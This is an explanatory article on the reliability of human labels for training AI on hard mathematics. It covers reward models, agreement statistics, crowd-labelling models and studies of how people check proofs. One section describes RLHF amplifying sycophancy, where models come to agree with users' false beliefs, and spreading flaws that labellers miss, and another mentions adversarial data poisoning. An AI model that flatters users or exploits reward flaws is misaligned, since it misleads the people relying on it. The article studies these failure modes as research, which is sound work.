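# How reliable are human labels on difficult technical material used to train AI?

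## How human labels train models and how their quality is measured

In machine learning, a label is a judgement that someone attaches to a piece of data for training or testing a model, such as that a step is wrong or that answer A is better than answer B. A labeller is anyone who supplies labels, whether they are called an annotator, contractor, grader or judge. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. After this stage, which is the longest, a model continues documents instead of answering questions, so it needs further training with labels. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. When Llama 3.1 405B, with no later training, had to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then added fragments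 about gambling law, plant breeders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through later training that uses labels, answered in two sentences.

Anyone can tell which of those replies is better, but few people can judge a proof in algebra, and a wrong label on one may sit unnoticed in the data. The label error rate is the share of labels that are wrong. Measuring it requires a reference label for each item, which is a label that the people running the study treat as correct. On hard material, the reference labels also come from people, usually experts with advanced training in the subject.

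### Four labels for one problem

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro algebra problem A6 from the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist and had mathematicians read its solution step by step. One step looks like routine algebra but is wrong. It takes an equality between polynomials that the model had established for a single input and treats it as true for every input, which would force the coefficients to match. Different polynomials can be equal at a single input. For example, x² and 2x − 1 both equal 1 when x = 1.

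A mathematician could label this problem in four ways. The most laborious is to write out a full solution, which the model then learns to imitate, including any mistakes. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive word of the solution more probable. Practitioners call this supervised fine-tuning, and it uses the same word-prediction method as the model's original training, but on hand-picked text.

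Alternatively the labeller reads two solutions and picks the better one. A model cannot copy a choice between A and B, so the choice enters training by a detour. Developers first fit a reward model, usually a language model with an altered last layer that returns a single number, the score r, for a problem and a proposed solution. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

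P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct. Both solutions to A6 could contain the same faulty step, and the labeller might still prefer one for its clarity.

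In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the labellers. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads each answer, so any bias in the labels spreads through the reward model to every answer it scores. Lambert describes the score as at best a proxy for what developers want, and one that training can over-optimise.

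In mathematics, labellers can also judge each step of a solution. For *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked labellers to mark the first major mistake in each solution to school-level word problems. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from there on counted as incorrect, so 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 step labels. The public PRM800K collection also contains step labels. Developers use such labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. Step labels are useful because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model on final answers alone, labellers found faulty reasoning in about 20% of the solutions that ended in the right number, compared with about 11% for a model trained to imitate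 human-written solutions.

The remaining option is to grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria, each worth some points. A rubric for A6 might give five points for proving that the polynomials agree everywhere and take off two for matching coefficients after a check at one value. Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that calls for 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 for things a good answer contains and −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. An AI judge, a language model that grades in place of a human, normally does the scoring, and developers use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Language models now write many of the rubrics too. When an expert writes one, they have to decide in advance how to grade every solution, so the rubric may not cover mistakes that nobody foresaw.

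### Checking and solving

Comparing, marking and grading don't require the labeller to solve the problem. Lambert calls it a core intuition of the field that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier, for both people and AI models, than writing a good one. In mathematics, checking is easier because the solution already contains the idea, which someone solving A6 would have to find among many that lead nowhere. The checker only has to check, line by line, whether each claim follows from the ones before.

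Pandit and colleagues looked for this advantage in three AI models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) by having each grade its own olympiad solutions. On all but a few problems, each model agreed with the mathematicians' grades on a larger share of steps than it had got right when solving. This is easier than it sounds, because a checker that approves every step agrees with the mathematicians on exactly the correct steps, so its checking score equals its solving score. To score higher, a model only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones.

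Counting correct and incorrect steps separately is more informative. Over the whole set of solutions, GPT-5 recognised 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the incorrect ones. Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model, recognised 98% and caught 10%. Across 23 language models, weaker checkers came closer to approving everything, and their ranking as checkers roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some baseline ability to solve problems. The typical error is a false positive, in which the checker approves wrong work. Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model from ByteDance, approved the bad step in A6 and did not mention the missing generalisation.

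Checking has less of an advantage over solving when a wrong solution looks right. All three checkers found it easier to catch the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three, than those of the two stronger models. Errors in a clumsy solution are easy to spot, but a strong solver's wrong solution has sound notation, standard steps and a single gap. To see the gap, the checker must know what the argument needed at that point, which is a good part of knowing how to solve the problem. RLHF probably makes this worse, because it favours whatever the reward model scores highly, and an error that labellers tend to miss doesn't lower the score.

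Human checking is slow. Even with the official solutions, the mathematicians in *Hard2Verify* took 90 minutes on average to grade one response, and up to four hours for the longest. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad also get an average of 90 minutes per problem, with four and a half hours for three problems.

Outside mathematics, checking can lose its advantage over producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of language models and invented facts, found that models were reliably better at checking facts than producing them only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. It also cites work by West and colleagues on tasks where models appear to generate better than they verify.

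### Agreement and correctness

When no reference labels exist, researchers can give the same items to two labellers and measure the agreement rate, which is the share of items that both label the same way. This rate measures only consistency, so two labellers who both wrongly accept the A6 step still count as agreeing.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as survey researchers treat a questionnaire answer, as a true value plus error, and separates the error by origin. Some items mislead everyone, some labellers consistently err in the same direction, perhaps because they lack training, and any labeller may make occasional mistakes when tired or distracted. The origin matters because occasional mistakes fall on different items for different labellers and so show up as disagreement, whereas an item that misleads everyone produces agreement.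 In data on 500 pairs of everyday sentences, where four labellers judged whether one sentence follows from the other, errors varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale of the paper's statistical model) and less between labellers (0.30). The material was not technical, and the figure for labellers is rough because there were only four of them.

Labellers sometimes disagree without either making an error. Chew and colleagues allow for labellers who hold different and stable views of what the right label is, as people do about whether a remark is offensive. Mathematics leaves less room for such differences, but it leaves some. Suppose step 5 of a solution is wrong and step 6 draws a valid conclusion from it. *Hard2Verify* instructed its mathematicians to mark step 6 wrong too, but an examiner who gives credit for method would mark it right. Labellers can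 also differ over how much detail a proof needs. On another shortlist problem, the mathematicians faulted a solution partly because it used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly the multiples of a number spread out, without specifying the estimate it relied on. Two competent people can understand such a step equally well and disagree about whether it needs more detail. Written guidelines raise agreement by setting a standard, but that standard isn't necessarily right for every purpose.

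### Kappa

A high agreement rate can also come from luck. If nearly all the solutions in a batch are correct, two labellers who stamp "correct" on almost everything without reading will almost always agree. Kappa, written κ, corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the general form:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate that chance would produce. In the most common version, Cohen's kappa, chance means that each labeller hands out labels at random but in their own usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Their worked example is a hypothetical one in which two obstetricians, A and C, sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate:

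| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

A and C agree on 17 of the 20 recordings, so p_o = 0.85. A calls 30% of the 20 abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal. By chance, both would say "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 and both "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so p_e = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

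Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In Uesato and colleagues' study, labellers agreed 92% of the time on the first wrong step in a training solution. Kappa was almost as high, at 0.915, because two people seldom pick the same step by chance. The researchers had already dropped the labellers who agreed least, which raises the figure a little. On test solutions, all of which had the right final answer, labellers agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound throughout, but kappa was only 0.34. Those two numbers imply that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to subtler mistakes, since the faulty step is often clear-cut when the final answer is wrong but can be hard to see when the answer is right. The rarity of faulty solutions also matters. For the model with the fewest errors, one labeller or the other flagged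 6.8% of the solutions but no solution was flagged by both, so they agreed on 93% of solutions without ever agreeing that one was faulty.

### From agreement to an error rate

With yes/no labels it is possible to go further and estimate the error rate from agreement, at the price of an assumption. Suppose that each of two labellers errs with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², and also when both are wrong, which has probability p², because with only two options two wrong labels are the same label. The agreement rate A is therefore

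A = (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

and, for labellers who are right more often than not,

p = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 82% gives √0.64 = 0.8 and so p = 10%, which means that labellers who disagree on nearly one item in five are each wrong on one in ten. For the 87% agreement that Uesato and colleagues report, p is about 7%. Those labels were used to measure rates of faulty reasoning, which ranged from 3.4% to 19.8% depending on the model, so the labellers' error rate was of the same order as the rates being measured.

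The formula's weak point is its assumption that labellers err independently. When they share mistakes, the error rate it gives is too low. Suppose that 10% of the items contain a flaw like the one in A6, which fools both labellers every time, and that on the other 90% they err independently with probability 11.3%. They agree on 80% of those other items, so overall agreement is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, the same as before. But each labeller's true error rate is now 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.113, or about 20%, twice what the formula gives. More generally, if c is the correlation between the two labellers' errors, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − c), so for any given amount of disagreement, a higher c means a higher p. Honest differences over standards have the opposite effect, raising the estimate because the formula counts them as errors.

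Random slips and shared mistakes also harm training differently. Suppose labellers compare a sound solution with a faulty one, and random slips lead one in ten to choose the faulty one. The scores that best fit their choices put the sound solution ahead by ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, so training still favours it. If the flaw fools 60% of them, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.4, so training favours the faulty solution. More labels from the same kind of people, or a majority vote among them, will not correct this.

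## What probability says about unreliable labellers

A majority vote does remove random slips, and elementary probability gives the size of the gain. Suppose three labellers judge whether a step is right, and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is correct when all three are correct or exactly two are:

P(majority correct) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Accuracy of each labeller | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
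|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Pooling cheap labels works on easy items. When each labeller is right 70% of the time, it already takes a majority vote of eleven to match one person who is right 92% of the time. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single labeller, and every added pair of labellers lowers its accuracy further. Guessing at random between two answers would score 50%, so 40% means that something about the item misleads people.

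Real batches mix the two cases. Suppose 80% of the items are plain and each labeller gets 90% of those right, while the other 20% contain a trap and each labeller gets only 20% of those right. Each labeller's overall accuracy is then 76%. If errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 85.5% of the time, but here it is right only 79.8% of the time. Adding labellers pushes the majority's accuracy towards 100% on the plain items and towards 0% on the traps, so overall accuracy levels off at 80%. Unanimous labels from three labellers are also less reliable. With independent errors, 3% of them would be wrong, but here 15% are, nearly all on traps.

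Labellers can make the same mistake without talking to each other. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) examine Condorcet's classical jury model, in which a jury becomes certain to reach the right verdict as it grows. They argue that the model only works if the truth itself is the last common cause of all the votes. In courtrooms and many expert panels, the last common cause is a body of evidence that everyone sees. For labellers, it is the written solution, and a solution that misleads one competent reader will probably mislead others.

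### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts a specialist and a beginner equally. Weighting them by skill would be better, but measuring skill seems to require the right answers, which the vote was supposed to supply. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for medical records, where a patient's true response may be unavailable. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, set out a very similar procedure for yes/no labels:

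1. Start from the votes. If two of three labellers call a step wrong, give it a probability of 2/3 of being wrong.
2. Treat these probabilities as the truth for the moment, and work out each labeller's error pattern: how often they flag wrong steps and how often they approve correct ones. Work out the overall share of wrong steps too.
3. Use the error patterns to recalculate the probability for each step with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the labellers who came out as accurate.
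4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the procedure estimates an accuracy of 95% for labeller A and 65% each for B and C, and half of all steps are wrong. A calls a step wrong, and B and C approve it. A wrong step would produce those three labels with probability 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.116, and a correct one with probability 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.021. The probability that the step is wrong is therefore about 85%, even though the majority approved it.

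Agreement rates alone can be enough to calculate each labeller's accuracy. If a labeller's accuracy is p, then w = 2p − 1 is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labelling. If errors are independent, and each labeller is equally accurate on right and wrong steps, the rate r at which labellers i and j agree satisfies 2r − 1 = w_i × w_j. Three labellers give three such equations for three unknowns. In the example, A agrees with each of B and C on 63.5% of items, while B and C agree with each other on 54.5%. So w_A² = 0.27 × 0.27 / 0.09 = 0.81, which makes w_A = 0.9 and A's accuracy 95%.

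*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) calls this simplified form the one-coin model. The two-coin model gives each labeller one accuracy for when the true answer is yes and another for when it is no. It suits technical material better because the typical error there is to approve something wrong. In *Hard2Verify*, Llama-3.3-70B objected to 10% of incorrect steps and 2% of correct ones, so it was five times as likely to object to an incorrect step. It approved 98% of correct steps and 90% of incorrect ones, so it was only 1.09 times as likely to approve a correct step. The two-coin model would therefore give its objections some weight and its approvals almost none.

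The method of Raykar and colleagues also trains a classifier on measurements of each item and treats its prediction as further evidence. They tested it with simulated radiologists labelling 2,115 regions from mammograms, where biopsies had shown which regions were malignant. They measured the chance that a malignant region would get a higher score than a benign one. With two experts and three novices, this was 0.991 for the method's estimated labels and 0.962 for majority voting. With one expert and seven novices, the difference was larger (0.967 against 0.872). However, the simulated radiologists were designed to make errors independently of one another. On 75 breast lesions labelled by four real radiologists, the estimated labels were hardly better than the majority vote (0.944 against 0.937), although the classifier improved more over one trained on majority votes (0.879 against 0.828).

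Raykar and colleagues concede that independence is not true in general, since almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, deal with that by estimating how hard each item is. In their model, GLAD, the probability that a labeller gets an item right is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the labeller's expertise and β, which is always positive, is larger for easier items. A labeller with α = 2 gets an item with β = 1 right 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.25 only 62% of the time.

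In a simulation where half the items were hard, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of all items, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid–Skene method and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but majority voting would almost never be wrong with that ratio, and the reported error rates fit a ratio of 1 to 25. In a real task, distinguishing genuine from social smiles in 160 photographs, GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the images, compared with 72% for majority voting.

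GLAD can't represent a wrong step that looks right to most competent readers, like the one in A6, and this limitation matters for hard mathematics. As an item gets harder, a labeller with positive expertise (α) drops towards 50% accuracy but never below it. A labeller with negative α is wrong more often than right on every item, so negative α can't describe a competent reader who is misled by a particular step.

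In the 2026 framework of Chew and colleagues, a sufficiently misleading item can pull every labeller below a 50% chance of labelling it correctly, because the framework adds the item's effect to the labeller's tendency instead of multiplying the two. But measuring that effect requires knowing which labels are wrong, and in their main test they used a consensus inferred from the data as the truth. If all four labellers made the same mistake on an item, the item would normally count as free of errors.

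Two months later, the labellers in that test also judged each other's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Some pairs accepted each other's work more often than either labeller's strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues warn that such a pair may share an interpretation, use the same faulty shortcut or have seen the same training examples, and that the pattern alone is not enough to tell which.

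### When reference labels are necessary

With a single labeller, no calculation can separate errors from correct labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that a continuous range of error rates and true answers fits the same data. Two labellers are generally not enough either without other information about the items. For example, A and B above agree on 63.5% of items, but so would two labellers who are each right 76% of the time. The formula that turns agreement into an error rate gives a single answer only because it assumes that both labellers err equally often.

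Even with three labellers, agreement rates can't show whether the labellers are mostly right or mostly wrong. If every w changes sign, every product w_i × w_j stays the same, so labellers who are right 95%, 65% and 65% of the time produce the same agreement rates as labellers who are right 5%, 35% and 35% of the time. According to *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014), researchers typically rule out the second case by assuming that each labeller, or the average labeller, is right at least half the time. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) likewise assumes that labels lean towards the truth. These assumptions may not hold for hard technical items.

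The other condition is independence, which means that once the true label is fixed, one labeller's answer carries no information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this as the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. Suppose an expert is always right, and two novices are right on 80% of items but make the same mistake on the other 20%. The novices agree with each other on every item, and the expert agrees with each of them on 80%. With these rates, the equations above reverse the true accuracies, giving the novices 100% and the expert 80%, and labelling more items would make these wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

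Such failures can make the more sophisticated method worse than a plain vote. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the Dawid–Skene method's error becomes exponentially small when the model holds, but adds that the method is sensitive to wrong assumptions, while majority voting is robust to them. For example, three independent labellers can outvote two who share a misconception, but a weighted method may rate those two as more skilled because they always agree.

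Some evidence of this comes from AI models used as judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how often two models accepted the same falsehood. In most tests on film reviews, the Dawid–Skene estimate was below the measured rate. Checking the models' answers for contradictions helped only partly, because a model that consistently swaps the true and false answers doesn't contradict itself. On three datasets, both models had made this swap in 23% to 73% of their joint errors.

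Reference labels break the deadlock because the estimates of labellers' skill have to fit the known answers. Whitehill and colleagues describe how to hold these answers fixed in GLAD. In the example with the expert and the novices, a few reference items with the common mistake would reveal the novices' errors. But the reference set has to contain such items. If a flaw occurs in 1% of solutions, developers need about 300 randomly chosen reference items for a 95% chance of including at least one with the flaw, and whoever labels that item has to notice it.

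### The price of random noise

When errors are random, a developer can also leave them in and collect more data. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out how much more is needed. They imagine a customs officer learning to recognise smugglers from past searches, in some of which officers missed contraband or blamed a traveller who was carrying someone else's. The officer picks, from a list of possible rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest search results.

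Suppose a fraction e of the labels have flipped at random. A rule that is wrong on a share R of items disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

(1 − e)R + e(1 − R) = e + R(1 − 2e)

A perfect rule still disagrees with a fraction e of the labels, and worse rules disagree with more, so the rules keep their ranking. But the gaps between them shrink. With 30% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule that is wrong on one item in ten disagrees with 34%, so the gap is four percentage points instead of ten. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so telling the rules apart takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples as it would with clean labels.

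| Share of labels flipped | Gap between a perfect rule and one that is 10% wrong | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 6 points | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 4 points | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 2 points | 25 times |
| 45% | 1 point | 100 times |

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a modern proof. With N candidate rules, the following number of examples is enough to keep the chosen rule's true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

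m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

The theorem assumes that each label flips independently, with the same probability, below one half, on every item. At one half, the labels carry no information. The list of rules must be finite and include the correct one, although Diochnos notes that a measure of complexity can replace N for infinite lists. Later bounds improve the dependence on ε but keep the noise factor. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that no learner, even one running on a quantum computer, can avoid this factor in general. Large neural networks don't choose from a list of rules, so the figures are only a guide for them, and only training experiments can show how much label noise harms them.

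Collecting several labels per item doesn't reduce the total number of labels needed. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares labelling many items once each with collecting enough votes on fewer items to make every label correct. The number of votes needed per item also grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², and the total is slightly higher than with single labels. If the only problem is random noise, a developer with plenty of unlabelled solutions may as well label new ones. Repeated labels still help identify which labellers are reliable.

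### Systematic error and optimisation

This result still holds when error rates differ between items, as long as the rate stays below one half on every item. Diochnos describes this version, called Massart noise, in which some items are harder for human experts than others. A low average error rate does not guarantee that every item meets this limit.

Suppose one solution in ten contains a particular subtle flaw, 60% of labellers miss it, and they make no other mistakes. Then only 6% of the labels are wrong. If those errors were random, about 30% more data would make up for them. But more data won't correct these errors, because most labels on flawed solutions are "correct". If the candidate rules include one that accepts the flaw but is otherwise right, that rule will match the most labels. A model that learns this rule will be wrong on 10% of solutions, compared with 6% for the labellers.

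A proof that Diochnos takes from Kearns and Li gives a similar result for an adversary who can replace whole examples. The adversary needs to control only about 4.8% of the data to stop any learner from guaranteeing an error below 5%. The proof uses two rules that differ on a single case, which makes up 5% of the items. The adversary adds copies of that case with the wrong label until both labels are equally common, so no amount of data is enough to tell which rule is right. The same happens without an adversary when half of the labellers miss a flaw, because the right and wrong labels are then equally common.

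RLHF goes further, because it searches for answers that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but its main equations apply to any unwanted behaviour. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score for that answer and β measures how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

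If 60% of labellers prefer a flawed solution, as in the earlier example, the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher than one without the flaw. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of a flawed solution by 1.5. If 10% of the model's solutions contained the flaw before training, 14% contain it after training at β = 1, 46% at β = 5 and 86% at β = 10. If only 10% of labellers had preferred the flawed solution, training at β = 1 would have cut the share to about 1%. Whether training spreads a flaw or reduces it therefore depends on whether most labellers miss it.

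Picking the highest-scoring of several solutions has the same effect. If flawed solutions always score higher than correct ones, the chance of picking a flawed one rises from 10% with one attempt to 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty.

These figures assume that all flawed solutions get one score and all sound ones another. Shapira and colleagues show that when scores vary, the average gap between flawed and sound solutions determines whether weak optimisation makes the flaw more or less common. Under strong optimisation, a few flawed answers with exceptionally high scores can spread the flaw. Optimisation cannot amplify a flaw that the model never produces. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and gaps shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

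More labels would not remove the bias, because the analysis already assumes a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons. Bias can also have causes other than ignorance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions that affect all labellers alike could push their labels in one direction, and that this bias could carry through to the trained model. The paper presents this as plausible but does not measure the effect.

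Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. A similar penalty for flawed proofs would require a way to detect the flaws that labellers miss.

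## Skill, practice and fatigue in human judgement outside AI

Whether a labeller catches a faulty step depends on how well they know the field, how much they have used that knowledge lately, and how closely they read that particular page. Their reliability can therefore change, although the Dawid–Skene method gives each labeller a fixed pattern of errors and GLAD gives each a fixed level of expertise. A doctorate is evidence that someone knew the field when they earned it, but only weak evidence that they are still fluent in it and no evidence that they are paying attention. Most of what researchers know about these influences comes from mathematics education and radiology.

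### Students judging proofs

Judging whether an argument proves a theorem is almost the same task as labelling an AI-written solution. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates, all the students in a course that introduces mathematics majors and future mathematics teachers to proof. The students read four arguments by earlier students for the statement that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Only one argument is valid. One faulty argument assumes the conclusion, n = 3m, and shows that n² is a multiple of 3, which proves the converse. Another goes from n² = 3x to the claim that 3 divides n without the step that needs proving.

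The students judged the arguments one at a time and then reread all four. The interviewer, who also taught their course, asked questions and explained conventions but never revealed which arguments were valid. At the end, the interviewer no longer accepted "unsure" as an answer.

| Judgement | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 26 |
| Wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Unsure | 9 | 0 |

The share of correct judgements rose from just under half to 81%, but the number of wrong ones fell only from eight to six. Most of the gain came from students who were unsure at first and later answered correctly. Selden and Selden suggest that without prompting the students would have done about as well as chance. The first judgements don't rule that out, because the students gave 23 definite answers and got 15 right, and coin-tossing would do at least that well about one time in ten.

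All eight of the students' wrong judgements at the start, and all six at the end, accepted an invalid argument, and none rejected the valid proof. The students mostly noticed local faults such as muddled notation, but the argument for the converse has tidy algebra after its opening line. At first, four students accepted that argument and two rejected it. One of the eight students said she could "see it better than the rest".

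Missing knowledge explains only part of this. Another student accepted the same argument, talked it over with the interviewer, fell silent for 30 seconds and then said it wasn't a proof, because it never showed n to be a multiple of 3. She knew enough to see the flaw but hadn't yet looked for it. The interviews don't cleanly test attention, though, because the interviewer's questions may have hinted at the flaws and no comparison group reread the arguments without an interviewer. Time alone was not enough, since one student spent 15 minutes on the first argument and still wrongly accepted it.

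Labelers can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. In Weber (2008), 6 of 13 undergraduates (46%) rejected a flawed proof, but only 2 (15%) did so for a legitimate reason. Yes/no labels would count all six as correct. Asking labelers to name the faulty step is useful because it shows which of them found a real fault.

### Experts and novices on the same proofs

Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. The students had strong school results and two semesters of proof-based calculus and linear algebra. Both groups read the four arguments from Selden and Selden and two others on a screen that tracked their eye movements. Every theorem was true, so nobody could reject an argument by showing that its conclusion was false.

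| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, muddled odd and even cases | 0 | 9 |
| Divisibility by 3, by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| Divisibility by 3, key step missing | 5 | 4 |
| Divisibility by 3, converse | 0 | 11 |
| Integral of 1/x, by a limit | 6 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | 0 | 8 |

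Inglis and Alcock regard three of the arguments as clearly mistaken: the muddled cases, the converse and the one about primes. The last relies on the false claim that any number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. For example, 21 leaves remainder 1, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. The mathematicians rejected these arguments in all 36 of their judgements, while the undergraduates accepted them in 28 of 54 (52%).

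Neither group took significantly longer overall. The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about the same number of seconds on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words in between, where most of the logic is. They also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for the unstated reason why one line follows from another.

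These studies apply more directly to labelling than any others outside AI. They suggest that a year of university mathematics does not prepare someone to catch plain logical errors in half a page of elementary number theory. They are less informative about experts, because a mathematician's perfect record on three short arguments with clear mistakes does not predict how they will do on a long solution with one subtle gap.

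### When experts disagree

The mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three arguments. Five of the twelve rejected the proof by contradiction, which Selden and Selden had treated as valid, and five accepted the argument with the missing step, which the Seldens had treated as invalid. In an earlier test by Weber, eight mathematicians disagreed less. They were unanimous about two of the four divisibility arguments, while one dissented on the third and two on the fourth.

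Such splits affect reference labels. If a developer drew three of the twelve mathematicians at random and took a majority vote, the panel would reject the proof by contradiction 36% of the time. Averaged over all six arguments, two mathematicians picked at random from the twelve would agree 73% of the time. The formula that converts agreement into an error rate would put each mathematician's error rate at 16%, although none of them made a mistake on the clear cases.

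Some of the mathematicians explained their verdicts. One rejected the proof by contradiction because its parts were in the wrong order and poorly explained. Another objected that the argument about 1/x did not make clear how the exponential function and the logarithm were defined, but thought it would probably work. Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for the disagreements. Some readers may have missed problems that others saw, in which case talking it over should resolve them. Or mathematicians may apply different standards for how much a proof can leave out.

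A larger study suggests that mathematicians disagree about proofs because their standards differ. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually kept their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, which would be surprising if they had merely overlooked the problem. However, people can be slow to admit a mistake, and those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. Giaquinto's seminar talk *Mathematical proof* (2016) disputed the conclusion that there is probably no objective standard of proof, arguing that the data do not support it.

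Mathematicians disagree less about typical proofs than about unusual ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians and found a strong consensus that the typical ones were valid. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that agreement was over 98% on three of the arguments, but only 62% accepted one that relied on a computer and 39% accepted one that relied on a picture. The mathematicians knew that colleagues might judge those two differently.

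Disagreement among expert labellers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing their reasons. When they disagree about omitted detail, a written standard would help more than a better-qualified labeller. But training people in a shared scheme does not guarantee agreement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students spent a semester learning to classify evaluative sentences in TED talks and still did not reach high agreement. That task is far more subjective than checking a proof, and the students were not native speakers of English.

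### Regular practice

Two people with advanced training can differ greatly in fluency. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave a handful of university students an hour to solve 20 problems by hand for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, which introduced a collection of competition problems for secondary-school students. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics solved 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90% and missed the rest because of small arithmetic errors.

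The problems require little beyond school mathematics, so knowledge of the field probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the two people also differed in talent and interest, and with only one person of each kind, the effects of those differences can't be separated from the effect of practice. The medallist's score of 18 out of 20 is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. The test measured solving under time pressure, which is a different skill from judging someone else's solution.

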